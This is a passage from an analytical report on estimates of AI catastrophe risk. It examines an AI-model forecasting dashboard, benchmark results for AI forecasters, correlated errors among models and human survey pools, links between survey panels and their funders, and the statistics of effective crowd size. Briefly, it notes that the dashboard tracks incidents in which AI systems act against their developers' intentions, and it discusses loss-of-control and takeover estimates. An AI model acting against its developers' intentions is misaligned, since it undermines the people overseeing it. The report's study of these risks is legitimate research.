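Harford gave the AI forecasters' estimates as less than 0.5% by 2030, less than 5% by 2050, and 8.5% by 2050 for any cause. The 2030 and any-cause figures match the September run, but for the other 2050 figure that run gave 6%, not less than 5%. Harford may have read the dashboard in a different week, since a drop of just over two points in one model's answer could bring the median below 5%. However, the exact match on 8.5% makes a mistake look more likely.

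With only four models, each one can strongly affect the median. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%, and only Opus 5's forecast was low. If a newer model with a forecast of 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to between 6.75% and 7.5% even though nothing in the world had changed. The human panel avoids this problem by keeping the same members each time. The institute could avoid it too by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks whenever it replaces one.

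### Accuracy on short-range questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's main reason for trusting these forecasts is that AI systems have become good at forecasting in general. On ForecastBench, the institute's own test, the median member of the public ranked 22nd by October 2025, down from second a year earlier. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were then still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, built by Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time,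 so the result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the institute considers them a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. But forecasters also receive the market's current price, and copying it is hard to beat. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their high rank on market questions may depend heavily on the market's price.

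Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received. The company also objects that superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts in the 2024 exercise that set the human standard. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise often, so the test probably understates what they can do.

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

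| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals are still better (p = 0.935), so Good Judgment's remark that they had won every season "by a large margin" is out of date. Individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in another Metaculus contest, which was open to everyone. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such agent.

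Most of these results come from systems that AIRO doesn't use. The best ones on ForecastBench came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into sub-questions, filters the news and combines several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialised systems, which is a small gap at the current pace of improvement.

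A bigger problem is that these tests mostly score short-term forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the ones with the shortest deadlines, and Metaculus's contest is also limited to short-term questions. A system's success at predicting next month's conflict deaths or interest rates is little evidence that it can forecast events in 2050.

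### Conditional questions and AI progress

AIRO also relies on two kinds of forecast at which AI systems have done poorly. In one, the conditional forecast, the institute asks each model how likely catastrophe would be if AI abilities in March 2027 were at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. On that assumption, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts think the systems still trail top superforecasters and expect gradual improvement.

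Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the next election. It could be correct because a bad economy helps them win, in which case it would not be evidence about the effect of their policies. The institute is studying this difference between correlation and causation with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe its effects, which they can't do with AI policy.

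The other weakness is in forecasting AI progress, which Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI did so in September. The conditional answers from AIRO's models imply that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe. If the models also underestimate progress, then by those answers their estimates of the risk are too low.

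### Many runs of one model

A hundred answers from one model to the same question still come from only one forecaster. The data in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, show why. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access.

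Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers, and chance differences between runs accounted for the rest. Averaging five runs raised the share due to lasting differences to 85%. Since the models' averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a single run must typically differ from the model's own long-run average by about 4 points. Averaging five runs reduces that difference to 1.8 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.4.

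A weekly figure from single runs could move a good deal by chance, so repeating the runs is worthwhile. But repetition only measures more exactly what the model tends to answer. If a model tends to answer 10% and the right figure is 1%, a million runs will still produce a figure near 10%.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using many models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kauk's models agreed closely with each other, more so than the researchers who had answered the same question in 2023.

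| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23 points |

If the right figure is below 3.5%, about 95% of the models are too high, and if it is above 15.8%, about 95% are too low. An identity from statistics shows how little averaging can then do:

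individuals' average squared error = squared error of their mean + (standard deviation)².

Suppose the right figure is 1%. The models' mean is then 9.2 points too high, and their average squared error is 84.6 + 21.2 = 105.8. Averaging their forecasts removes only the 21.2, a fifth of the total, whereas averaging the researchers' forecasts removes about 70%. The other 240 models therefore add little to the first, and the effective number of forecasters is much lower than 241. The models' agreement doesn't make them wrong, since their mean would still be closer to 1% than the researchers' mean.

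Models also appear to share mistakes on questions with known answers. When leading models predicted the matches of a football tournament in 2026, they agreed with one another far more often than they were right, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy. They predicted too few draws and goals. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, most would have cancelled out in a team that large.

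Some people who build forecasting bots include a model from another developer because its errors overlap less with the others'. AIRO selects models for ability, and at launch its four models came from two companies. Adding models from other companies might improve the median even if they scored slightly lower on the index.

### Human estimates in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes the surveys, interviews and essays that the human figures come from. Kauk found words such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters" in 18% of the models' explanations. The count is rough because it includes vague phrases such as "experts disagree" and misses cases where a model drew on a survey without mentioning it.

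The models' 10% differs from the researchers' median for the same question but matches their median for the version about losing control of AI, which 88% of the models' answers named as the most likely cause. Ten percent is also the figure that Ord, Hinton and Hubinger made familiar. The match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the models had learned from the public debate rather than from a particular survey.

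Other results are harder to explain by repetition alone. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Kauk suggests that better models' estimates may reflect some knowledge of what AI can do, but adds that the results don't show this. Estimates also vary less among models released since March 2026 than among older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. The newer models may be converging on a better answer, or their developers may be using more of the same training data. Kauk proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

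AIRO's models can also find human estimates on the web, including misreported ones. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, although Amodei's wording was vaguer. AIRO's own figures are now online too, so each week's forecasts could partly repeat the previous week's. The institute could test for this by blocking, in some runs, pages that contain forecasts and comparing the answers, though that wouldn't remove what the models had already learned in training.

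### Cheap questions and smaller harms

The first argument for AI forecasters is their low cost. All 3,330 of Kauk's queries cost about $35, or one cent each, while an expert on the institute's human panel earns about $167 per survey. AIRO's web research must cost more per answer, but it is still practical to ask about every deadline and size of harm each week in the same words. This isn't possible with a human panel because its members get tired.

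AIRO's published probabilities are also consistent with one another. They rise with each later deadline, and the probability of catastrophe from AI never exceeds that of catastrophe from any cause. By contrast, the AI Impacts respondents, as a group, gave a higher probability to the narrower cause than to the broader one.

AIRO's greatest advantage may be that it covers harms small enough to happen and be counted. According to Harford, these start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and he thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from them. The institute tracks human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. As in the MIT study, the thresholds don't require deaths, and $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths.

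If the models kept underestimating billion-pound harms, there would be reason to doubt their estimates for larger harms too, provided that small and large harms have similar causes. But a costly cyberattack by criminals, for example, would reveal little about whether people could lose control of AI. The institute also always uses the highest-scoring models, so by the time the 2030 questions have answers, newer models will probably have replaced all four that made the launch forecasts, and the scores will belong to models no longer on the dashboard. If the institute kept one of the original models running alongside its successors for as long as the developer made it available, at least one AI forecaster would have a record of several years.

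## The people, institutions and funders the pools share

The Forecasting Research Institute organised four of the twelve pools in the table below, and Open Philanthropy is the largest known funder of five. The key question is about extinction, takeover or catastrophe in every row except *AI 2027*, whose forecasters estimated dates.

| Pool and year | Invited | Answered the key question | How people joined | Organiser | Largest known funder |
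|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus extinction question, since 2017 | Open to anyone | About 1,800 | Volunteered | Metaculus | Open Philanthropy |
| Safety researchers, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | Worked on long-term AI risk | Rob Bensinger | Unknown |
| AI researchers, 2022 | About 4,271 | 311 | Published at NeurIPS or ICML | AI Impacts | Unknown |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Unknown | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | Public call and letters to institutions | Forecasting Research Institute | Unknown |
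| Samotsvety, 2022 | Team members | Unknown | Strong records in competitions | Samotsvety | Unknown |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,637 | Published at one of six venues | AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy |
| Sceptics and concerned, 2023 | Unknown | 22 | Chosen for their opinions | Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy |
| Review of Carlsmith's premises, 2023 | Unknown | 21 | Chosen for past accuracy | Good Judgment | Open Philanthropy |
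| *AI 2027* timeline model, 2025 | Unknown | 5 | Team members and a forecasting company | *AI 2027* team | Unknown |
| Biosecurity panel, 2025 | Unknown | 46 experts, 22 generalists | Several sources, including workshops | Forecasting Research Institute | Unknown |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025 | 4,013 experts on lists, 172 by referral, 67 superforecasters | Probably 200 or more experts | Lists and colleagues' referrals | Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy |
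| MIT risk study, 2026 | 826, plus an unknown number | Up to 272 | Invitation or self-nomination | MIT FutureTech | Unknown |

Open Philanthropy may also have helped pay for some of the pools whose funder is unknown. In October 2021, eight months before the tournament began, it supported planning work by Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist. It later awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the tournament. Open Philanthropy also supported AI Impacts in June 2022, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Grace and colleagues opened their 2022 survey on 12 June.

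### People who appear in more than one pool

The clearest overlap is between the tournament and the 22-person project that followed it. Rosenberg and colleagues took all 11 of their sceptics from the tournament, including the two who weren't superforecasters, and favoured people whose written reasoning had impressed the research team or other participants. The sceptics' median of 0.12% therefore comes from people who had given low answers a year earlier. Citing both exercises as evidence that careful forecasters see little risk counts those 11 people twice.

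Superforecasters first earned the title in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock co-led, and the company Good Judgment now manages the pool. Of these forecasters, 89 took part in the 2022 tournament, nine in the 22-person project, 21 in the review of Carlsmith's premises and 60 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. That adds up to 179 places, but the nine had all been in the tournament, so between 89 and 170 different people filled them.

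Some people have probably answered more than one AI Impacts survey, but the overlap is limited. Every round has included NeurIPS and ICML authors, and many researchers publish at those conferences year after year. Grace presumes in the AI Impacts FAQ that some people remember taking an earlier round. Grace and colleagues sent the 2022 survey to a random half of the previous year's authors at those two conferences, and the 2023 survey to every author they could reach from six venues. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, so at most 27% of the 2023 respondents had also answered in 2022.

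The forecaster Eli Lifland has links to several of the small teams. Lifland helped found Samotsvety, reviewed Carlsmith's report, chose parameters for the *AI 2027* timeline model and calculated the effect of Anthropic's training delay. Rosenberg and colleagues also thank Lifland for comments on their report. A reader who found similar views in several of these sources might mistake them for independent confirmation. This is less of a problem for Samotsvety's 25% than for the others, because the team combined several people's forecasts. It is unknown how many Samotsvety members also forecast on Metaculus.

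Even the celebrity lists and the mass surveys overlap. Dan Hendrycks, whom Shendruk lists at more than 80%, is one of hundreds of respondents to the 2023 survey who let Grace and colleagues print their names. The paper separately thanks him for help with the research. As one of 2,778 respondents, he can't move the survey's median, but his figure stands out on a list of five.

### Ties to effective altruism

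The effective altruism movement treats AI risk as a priority. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament quotes its report as saying that the sample "drew heavily" from this community. Of the participants, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended its meetups, or about 34 experts and eight superforecasters if everyone answered the question. Attending a meetup is a weak tie, and some may have gone once out of curiosity.

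The tournament reports its headline medians by field of expertise, not by ties to the movement, so they don't show whether people with ties gave higher forecasts. The answers on nuclear war are an indirect test. People in the movement usually rate nuclear war as a much smaller threat to human survival than AI. Toby Ord, for example, put the two existential risks at 0.1% and 10% over a century. If the movement's views had produced the experts' high figure for AI, the experts should have been much closer to the superforecasters on nuclear war.

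| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| From nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The ratios are almost the same, although the gap in percentage points is far wider for AI. The nuclear experts' median was also more than five times Ord's estimate, even though Ord's category is broader than extinction. This suggests that much of the difference came from something common to both fields. For example, people who volunteer for months of debate about existential risk may be unusually worried about their own subject. The test is rough because the tournament had only 12 nuclear experts and the 42% isn't broken down by field.

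In the 22-person project, participants' ties can't be separated from their opinions, because the institute looked for concerned participants partly in the effective altruism community. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more informative because correcting for such ties barely changed its early results, although none of those results were about catastrophe.

Most people in the mass surveys have no known tie to the movement or to AI safety. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and reports that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But Grace treats the 10.3% who had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines as a rough upper limit on the share in the AI safety community. Leaving these people out doesn't change the 5% median, so community ties can't explain it, though they may contribute to the higher figures from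 smaller panels.

Closely connected groups can also give low estimates. Superforecasters are one such group, and they gave 0.38% in the tournament and 1% in the review of Carlsmith's premises. If shared membership is a reason to treat two high figures as less than two separate confirmations, the same applies to these two low ones.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy has made grants to all three organisations that produce the most-quoted group figures. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes many of the same grants on its own site. The table adds up the grants whose amounts are known.

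| Recipient | Largest grants | Known total |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $10,080,000 and $6,305,675 for its general work; $1,071,000 for the expert panel | $17.7 million |
| Metaculus | $5,500,000, $3,000,000 and $2,750,000 for its platform | $11.9 million |
| AI Impacts | $620,000 and $364,893; $345,000 for the 2023 survey | $1.4 million |

Together these come to about $31 million. The total is probably higher, since Open Philanthropy mentions a June 2018 grant to AI Impacts without giving the amount. A large part of the money had nothing to do with p(doom). The Metaculus total, for instance, includes $532,400 that Open Philanthropy recommended for tournaments between language models and human forecasters. The grants also don't show what fraction of each organisation's budget came from Open Philanthropy.

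The $1,071,000 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers two years. Paying the 277 experts who answered the second wave $2,000 a year each would cost $1,108,000 over that period, not counting prizes or payments to anyone else. Unless many experts leave, the panel must also draw on other money. This could come from the institute's general grants, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* dates the larger one to February 2025, four months before the first wave.

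### Influence on the answers

The sceptics' median hardly moved during the 22-person project, although Open Philanthropy had several opportunities to encourage high estimates, which a funder that worries about AI might prefer. Its staff recommended people for the concerned side and background reading for the sceptics. The main text was a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts, some of whom came from Open Philanthropy.

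The superforecasters Open Philanthropy paid to judge Carlsmith's premises also gave a much lower figure than Carlsmith, the foundation's own analyst. The foundation published that result, and it gave a prize for the write-up of a tournament in which superforecasters' estimates were lower still. If the foundation was trying to buy frightening numbers, it did not get them from these superforecasters.

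Grace answers the same suspicion about the AI Impacts surveys by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money, about $100,000 in all, goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias. Grace thinks it would be odd to spend that much on removing a bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder.

The point about easy money is weaker than it sounds. If funding is plentiful because a few wealthy donors worry about AI, the survey's possible funders may all hope for similar results. The payments are better evidence, although Grace concedes that someone who only wanted to look unbiased might also make them. The timing also supports Grace's case. Good Ventures dates the survey grant to August 2023, and two of the three extinction questions had already appeared in the 2022 survey, so that grant can't have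 influenced their wording.

Personal contact between funders and researchers is harder to assess. Ajeya Cotra was one of two Open Philanthropy staff who investigated a $50,000 grant to AI Impacts, and Grace and colleagues later thanked her for help with the 2023 survey. The acknowledgement doesn't show what that help was. It could have been comments on a draft of the paper, which would not have affected the answers of the 2,778 respondents.

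### Influence on the questions

Funders have much more say over which subjects get forecasts, and they state this openly. Open Philanthropy runs its forecasting programme from the part of the foundation that deals with global catastrophic risks. On the recommendation of an outside adviser, Carl Shulman, it paid Metaculus $100,000 for forecasts about the future of machine learning, under a type of contract it doesn't usually publish. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* gives reducing extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens as an example of what the $5.5 million would help people plan for. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* notes that Metaculus also runs tournaments on subjects its clients choose.

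The expert panel is a partial exception, because its subject seems to have widened. In an earlier description of the $1,071,000 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that the experts would forecast "potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". It now lists AI's capabilities, adoption and economic impacts, among other topics. The panel has followed the wider description and didn't address catastrophe until its ninth wave.

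Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey's first mention of human extinction. Journalists reported the extinction figure far more than its other results, so editors are partly responsible for the public's impression of what researchers were asked.

A funder's interest in extinction makes the number of published extinction estimates a poor guide to how much the forecasters themselves worry about it, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong. The University College London survey is a more direct guide, because researchers named their own worries in it.

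### Why nobody can count the people

This section covers only the overlaps that someone has made public. A full count would require every pool's list of names, and the organisers have good reasons to keep these private. Rosenberg and colleagues gave their 22 participants aliases, with initials from A to K for sceptics and P to Z for the others, so that people could argue frankly and the report could quote them. Grace and colleagues told everyone they invited that the results would be anonymous. A forecaster whom others on Metaculus know only by a username may also be a named expert on another panel.

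The Forecasting Research Institute could still report how many people took part in two or more of its four pools without naming them. Separate organisations could do the same by comparing coded versions of their email lists, if participants agreed.

Counting only the people who have identified themselves would overstate how much the pools overlap. People who agreed to be named in a survey, or who write online about a tournament they took part in, are probably more involved in these debates than other participants and more likely to have joined several pools.

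## How many independent judgments a pool contains

A complete list of names would show how many people stand behind the published figures, but not how many independent judgments they made. Two strangers on different panels can make the same mistake because they read the same essay. If the correlation (ρ) between any two members' errors is 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are equivalent to only about ten independent forecasters.

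The error correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody can yet measure it for forecasts of AI catastrophe. The calculation also applies only when the answers are used as forecasts of the event, so all 2,778 still count as a measure of what AI researchers believe.

### The effective number

Suppose n people forecast the same thing. Each person's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, and here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

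variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of k independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² / k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a decision maker gains from several sources whose errors are related. Suppose n equally accurate sources have errors with the same positive correlation, ρ, between each pair. Together they are worth k independent sources, and k is called the effective number. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

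| Pool size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (sceptics and concerned, 2023) | 22 | 18.2 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| 169 (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament) | 169 | 63.1 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 (AI Impacts survey, 2023) | 2,778 | 96.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

When ρ is 0.1, increasing the pool from 22 people to 2,778 lowers the typical error of the average from 38% of one person's error to 32%. A small pool can do better than a large one if its ρ is lower. With a ρ of 0.05, the 22 people would be equivalent to 10.7 independent forecasters, slightly more than the 2,778 people with a ρ of 0.1.

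The formula uses a single correlation, ρ, but in real pools some pairs of forecasters are more correlated than others. The 22 were half sceptics and half worried people, and two members of the same camp probably share more errors than two opponents do. This matters little if everyone's errors are about equally large, because ρ can then be the average correlation over all pairs. A bigger limitation is that the effective number is a count of independent forecasters as good as those in the pool, so it can't be used alone to compare pools of different quality. Ten independent people who have never thought about AI risk may be less accurate as a group than three who have studied it for years.

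New members help most when their errors differ from everyone else's. Suppose the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.3. Together, these people are equivalent to 3.26 independent forecasters. Another 900 similar people would raise this to 3.33, while a single outsider, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, could raise it to 4.26. That requires giving the outsider 23% of the weight, since equal weights for all 101 people would raise the total to only 3.32. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe an older result by Hogarth that recruiting people who lower the average correlation helps more than recruiting the most accurate individuals.

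The right weight for the outsider depends on ρ, though, and Huang, Broomell and Golman warn in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that small errors in estimated correlations can change such weights drastically, sometimes pushing them below zero or above one. An organiser would do better to recruit many outsiders than to calculate a precise weight for one.

### Why one question cannot reveal ρ

A forecast of AI catastrophe is the sum of the right figure, an error that everyone in the pool shares, and the forecaster's own error. Only the last differs between people, so it produces all the spread in their answers. If the right figure were ten points lower and the shared error ten points higher, no answer would change, so no calculation on the answers can distinguish the two cases.

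Wide disagreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Five people who answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% disagree widely, but if the right figure is 1%, all five are too high. Close agreement is just as hard to interpret. If ten doctors look at the same X-ray and all diagnose a broken wrist, they may agree because the break is obvious, but they could all be wrong if the film is labeled with the wrong patient's name.

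An answer to the question would reveal the shared error only once, and estimating a correlation takes many questions with known answers. The number needed depends on what an analyst wants to learn. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) considers the hardest version of the problem, finding the best way to combine forecasts from experts whose information may be related in any pattern. The number of past cases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts. If the experts' information is independent once the outcome is known, the upper bound on the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many experts there are.

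Estimating a single average correlation, ρ, takes far fewer cases than estimating the correlation between each pair of forecasters' errors. But there are no past cases of human extinction, so an analyst has to estimate ρ from forecasts on other subjects and hope that it also holds for extinction.

### Estimates from questions with known answers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate, which is for language models. Spiro compared the errors of three models from different companies on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. For human crowds, Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make any large pool equivalent to between about three and ten independent forecasters. Spiro took that range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues and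 did not measure it on the same questions.

Part of the 0.77 comes from chance in the events themselves rather than bad judgement. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two people who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would therefore have an error correlation of exactly 1, though neither has made a mistake. Averaging can't remove this part of the correlation either, so the formula still describes how little another forecaster adds, but a high ρ doesn't prove that forecasters share a bias.

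Older studies report much higher correlations for people, but these are between their judgments, not necessarily between their errors. Broomell and Budescu list correlations of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff forecasting how many pages *Time* magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Good forecasters' judgments rise and fall with the truth, so they correlate even if the errors don't. If the variance of the truth across cases is nine times that of each person's independent error, the judgments will have a correlation of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 and the errors a correlation of zero. Putting 0.9 into the formula would then reduce a thousand forecasters with independent errors to the equivalent of 1.1.

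*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds a significant correlation among the errors of professional economists who answer the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey. One possible reason is that their combined forecast underreacts to news, even though individual forecasters typically overreact.

Forecasters of AI progress have erred in the same direction, but the evidence doesn't give a value for ρ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their predictions. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion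 Tournament also underestimated AI progress, so an average of their forecasts would have been too low.

It is tempting to infer ρ from how quickly a crowd stops improving. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* finds only slow gains in accuracy after the first ten forecasters. The formula predicts this for any ρ below 1, since the variance of the average can also be written as

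ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n.

Only the second term shrinks as people join, and ten people remove nine-tenths of it whether ρ is 0.01 or 0.9. We therefore can't tell how large a crowd's shared error is from the fact that its accuracy levels off after ten members.

### Causes of shared error

Broomell and Budescu quote earlier writers who attribute correlation between experts to the same data, similar training, similar methods and open discussion. In AI risk, five causes of this correlation are worth separating because they need different remedies.

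Forecasters' judgments about AI are correlated partly because they share evidence. They can all see much the same test scores, product releases and company revenues. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of several clues plus some random error, and the correlation between the clues is central to how strongly the judgments correlate. If one forecaster relied only on test scores and another only on revenue, and neither made random errors, their judgments would correlate exactly as strongly as scores and revenue do. Both rise when AI improves, so the two forecasters are less independent than their different sources suggest. An organiser can fix this only by finding new evidence.

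Arguments can spread an error even when people have different facts. The case for AI catastrophe, like the case against it, reaches most people through a fairly small number of essays, books and podcasts. If a widely read argument has a subtle flaw, its readers will share it. People's professional training also affects which flaws they notice. Computer scientists may all be too quick to assume that a technical advance will leave the laboratory, and economists that the future will resemble past growth. Such habits may cancel out in a pool that mixes professions.

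Copying is different because it wastes independent judgments that people have already made. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts before giving their own to a decision maker. A simple case shows the cost. Five people form independent and equally good estimates. One of them is famous, and the other four each report the midpoint between their own estimate and the famous one. In the average of the five reports, the famous person's estimate has a weight of

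(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6,

and each of the others has 0.1. The effective number falls from 5 to 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5. All four of the copiers made their own forecasts more accurate, because each now averages two estimates instead of relying on one, but together they made the group's average worse. The remedy is to collect first answers before anyone sees anyone else's.

People may now also copy from the same language model. Spiro looked for this in forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By February 2023, the community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the answers language models would produce, but movement towards the correct answer explained the shift. This result isn't reassuring, because ChatGPT had been available for only two months and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

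Selection by opinion can bias a panel even if its members have never had any contact. Suppose a thousand people reason separately, and their answers spread evenly from 0% to 20% when the right figure is 10%. If only those above 10% join a panel, its average will be 15%, which is five points too high. Recruiting ten thousand more people in the same way won't lower it. Random invitations help, provided that people's opinions don't also determine who replies.

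### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on copying. In Zurich, 144 students in 12 groups of 12 answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates, they saw their group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and less accurate ones earned less or nothing, so conforming was not itself rewarded.

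Lorenz and colleagues found three effects when students could see other answers:

- The estimates moved much closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate.
- The truth moved towards the edge of the range. The researchers scored each group from 0, when the truth lay outside all 12 estimates, to 6, when it lay in the exact middle. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower.
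- The students became more confident, although the group as a whole had not improved.

"Undermine" is a strong word for the first effect. The answers became much more alike and the group's error did not rise, so the typical student must have become more accurate. The harm is to an outside reader, who sees 12 similar answers and mistakes them for 12 independent confirmations.

The first estimates are at least as relevant to AI surveys, because the students made them alone. Lorenz and colleagues took the geometric mean as the crowd's answer, since it suits numbers that range over several orders of magnitude. It was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. For example, it put the length of the border at 338 kilometres, when the actual length is 734. The 144 students tended to underestimate even before they could copy one another, so keeping survey respondents apart doesn't guarantee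 that their errors are independent.

Later work challenges the idea that social influence is bad in general. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a simple mathematical model and argues that the effect depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. In the Zurich experiment, for example, some students saw the ordinary average, which a few huge guesses had pulled upwards. Most of these students had guessed too low, so seeing the average moved them slightly towards the truth. On questions that people tend to overestimate, the same feedback could have made their guesses worse.

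Discussion may also affect people differently from bare numbers. The American radio station WBGO (2018) reported on experiments by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups talked before answering. Their errors fell, but only on the questions they had discussed. When the researchers asked 100 university students how their groups had reached agreement, the most common answer was that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", which the Zurich students could not do. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, agree with the Zurich team about cases where people decide one after another.

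Among the sources of published AI figures, Metaculus lets users see an existing forecast before they answer, and members of the 2022 tournament also exchanged reasons. Neither side in the tournament changed its forecasts much, so the debate can't have added much correlation among the forecasts or removed much of what was already there.

### Two researchers and one paper

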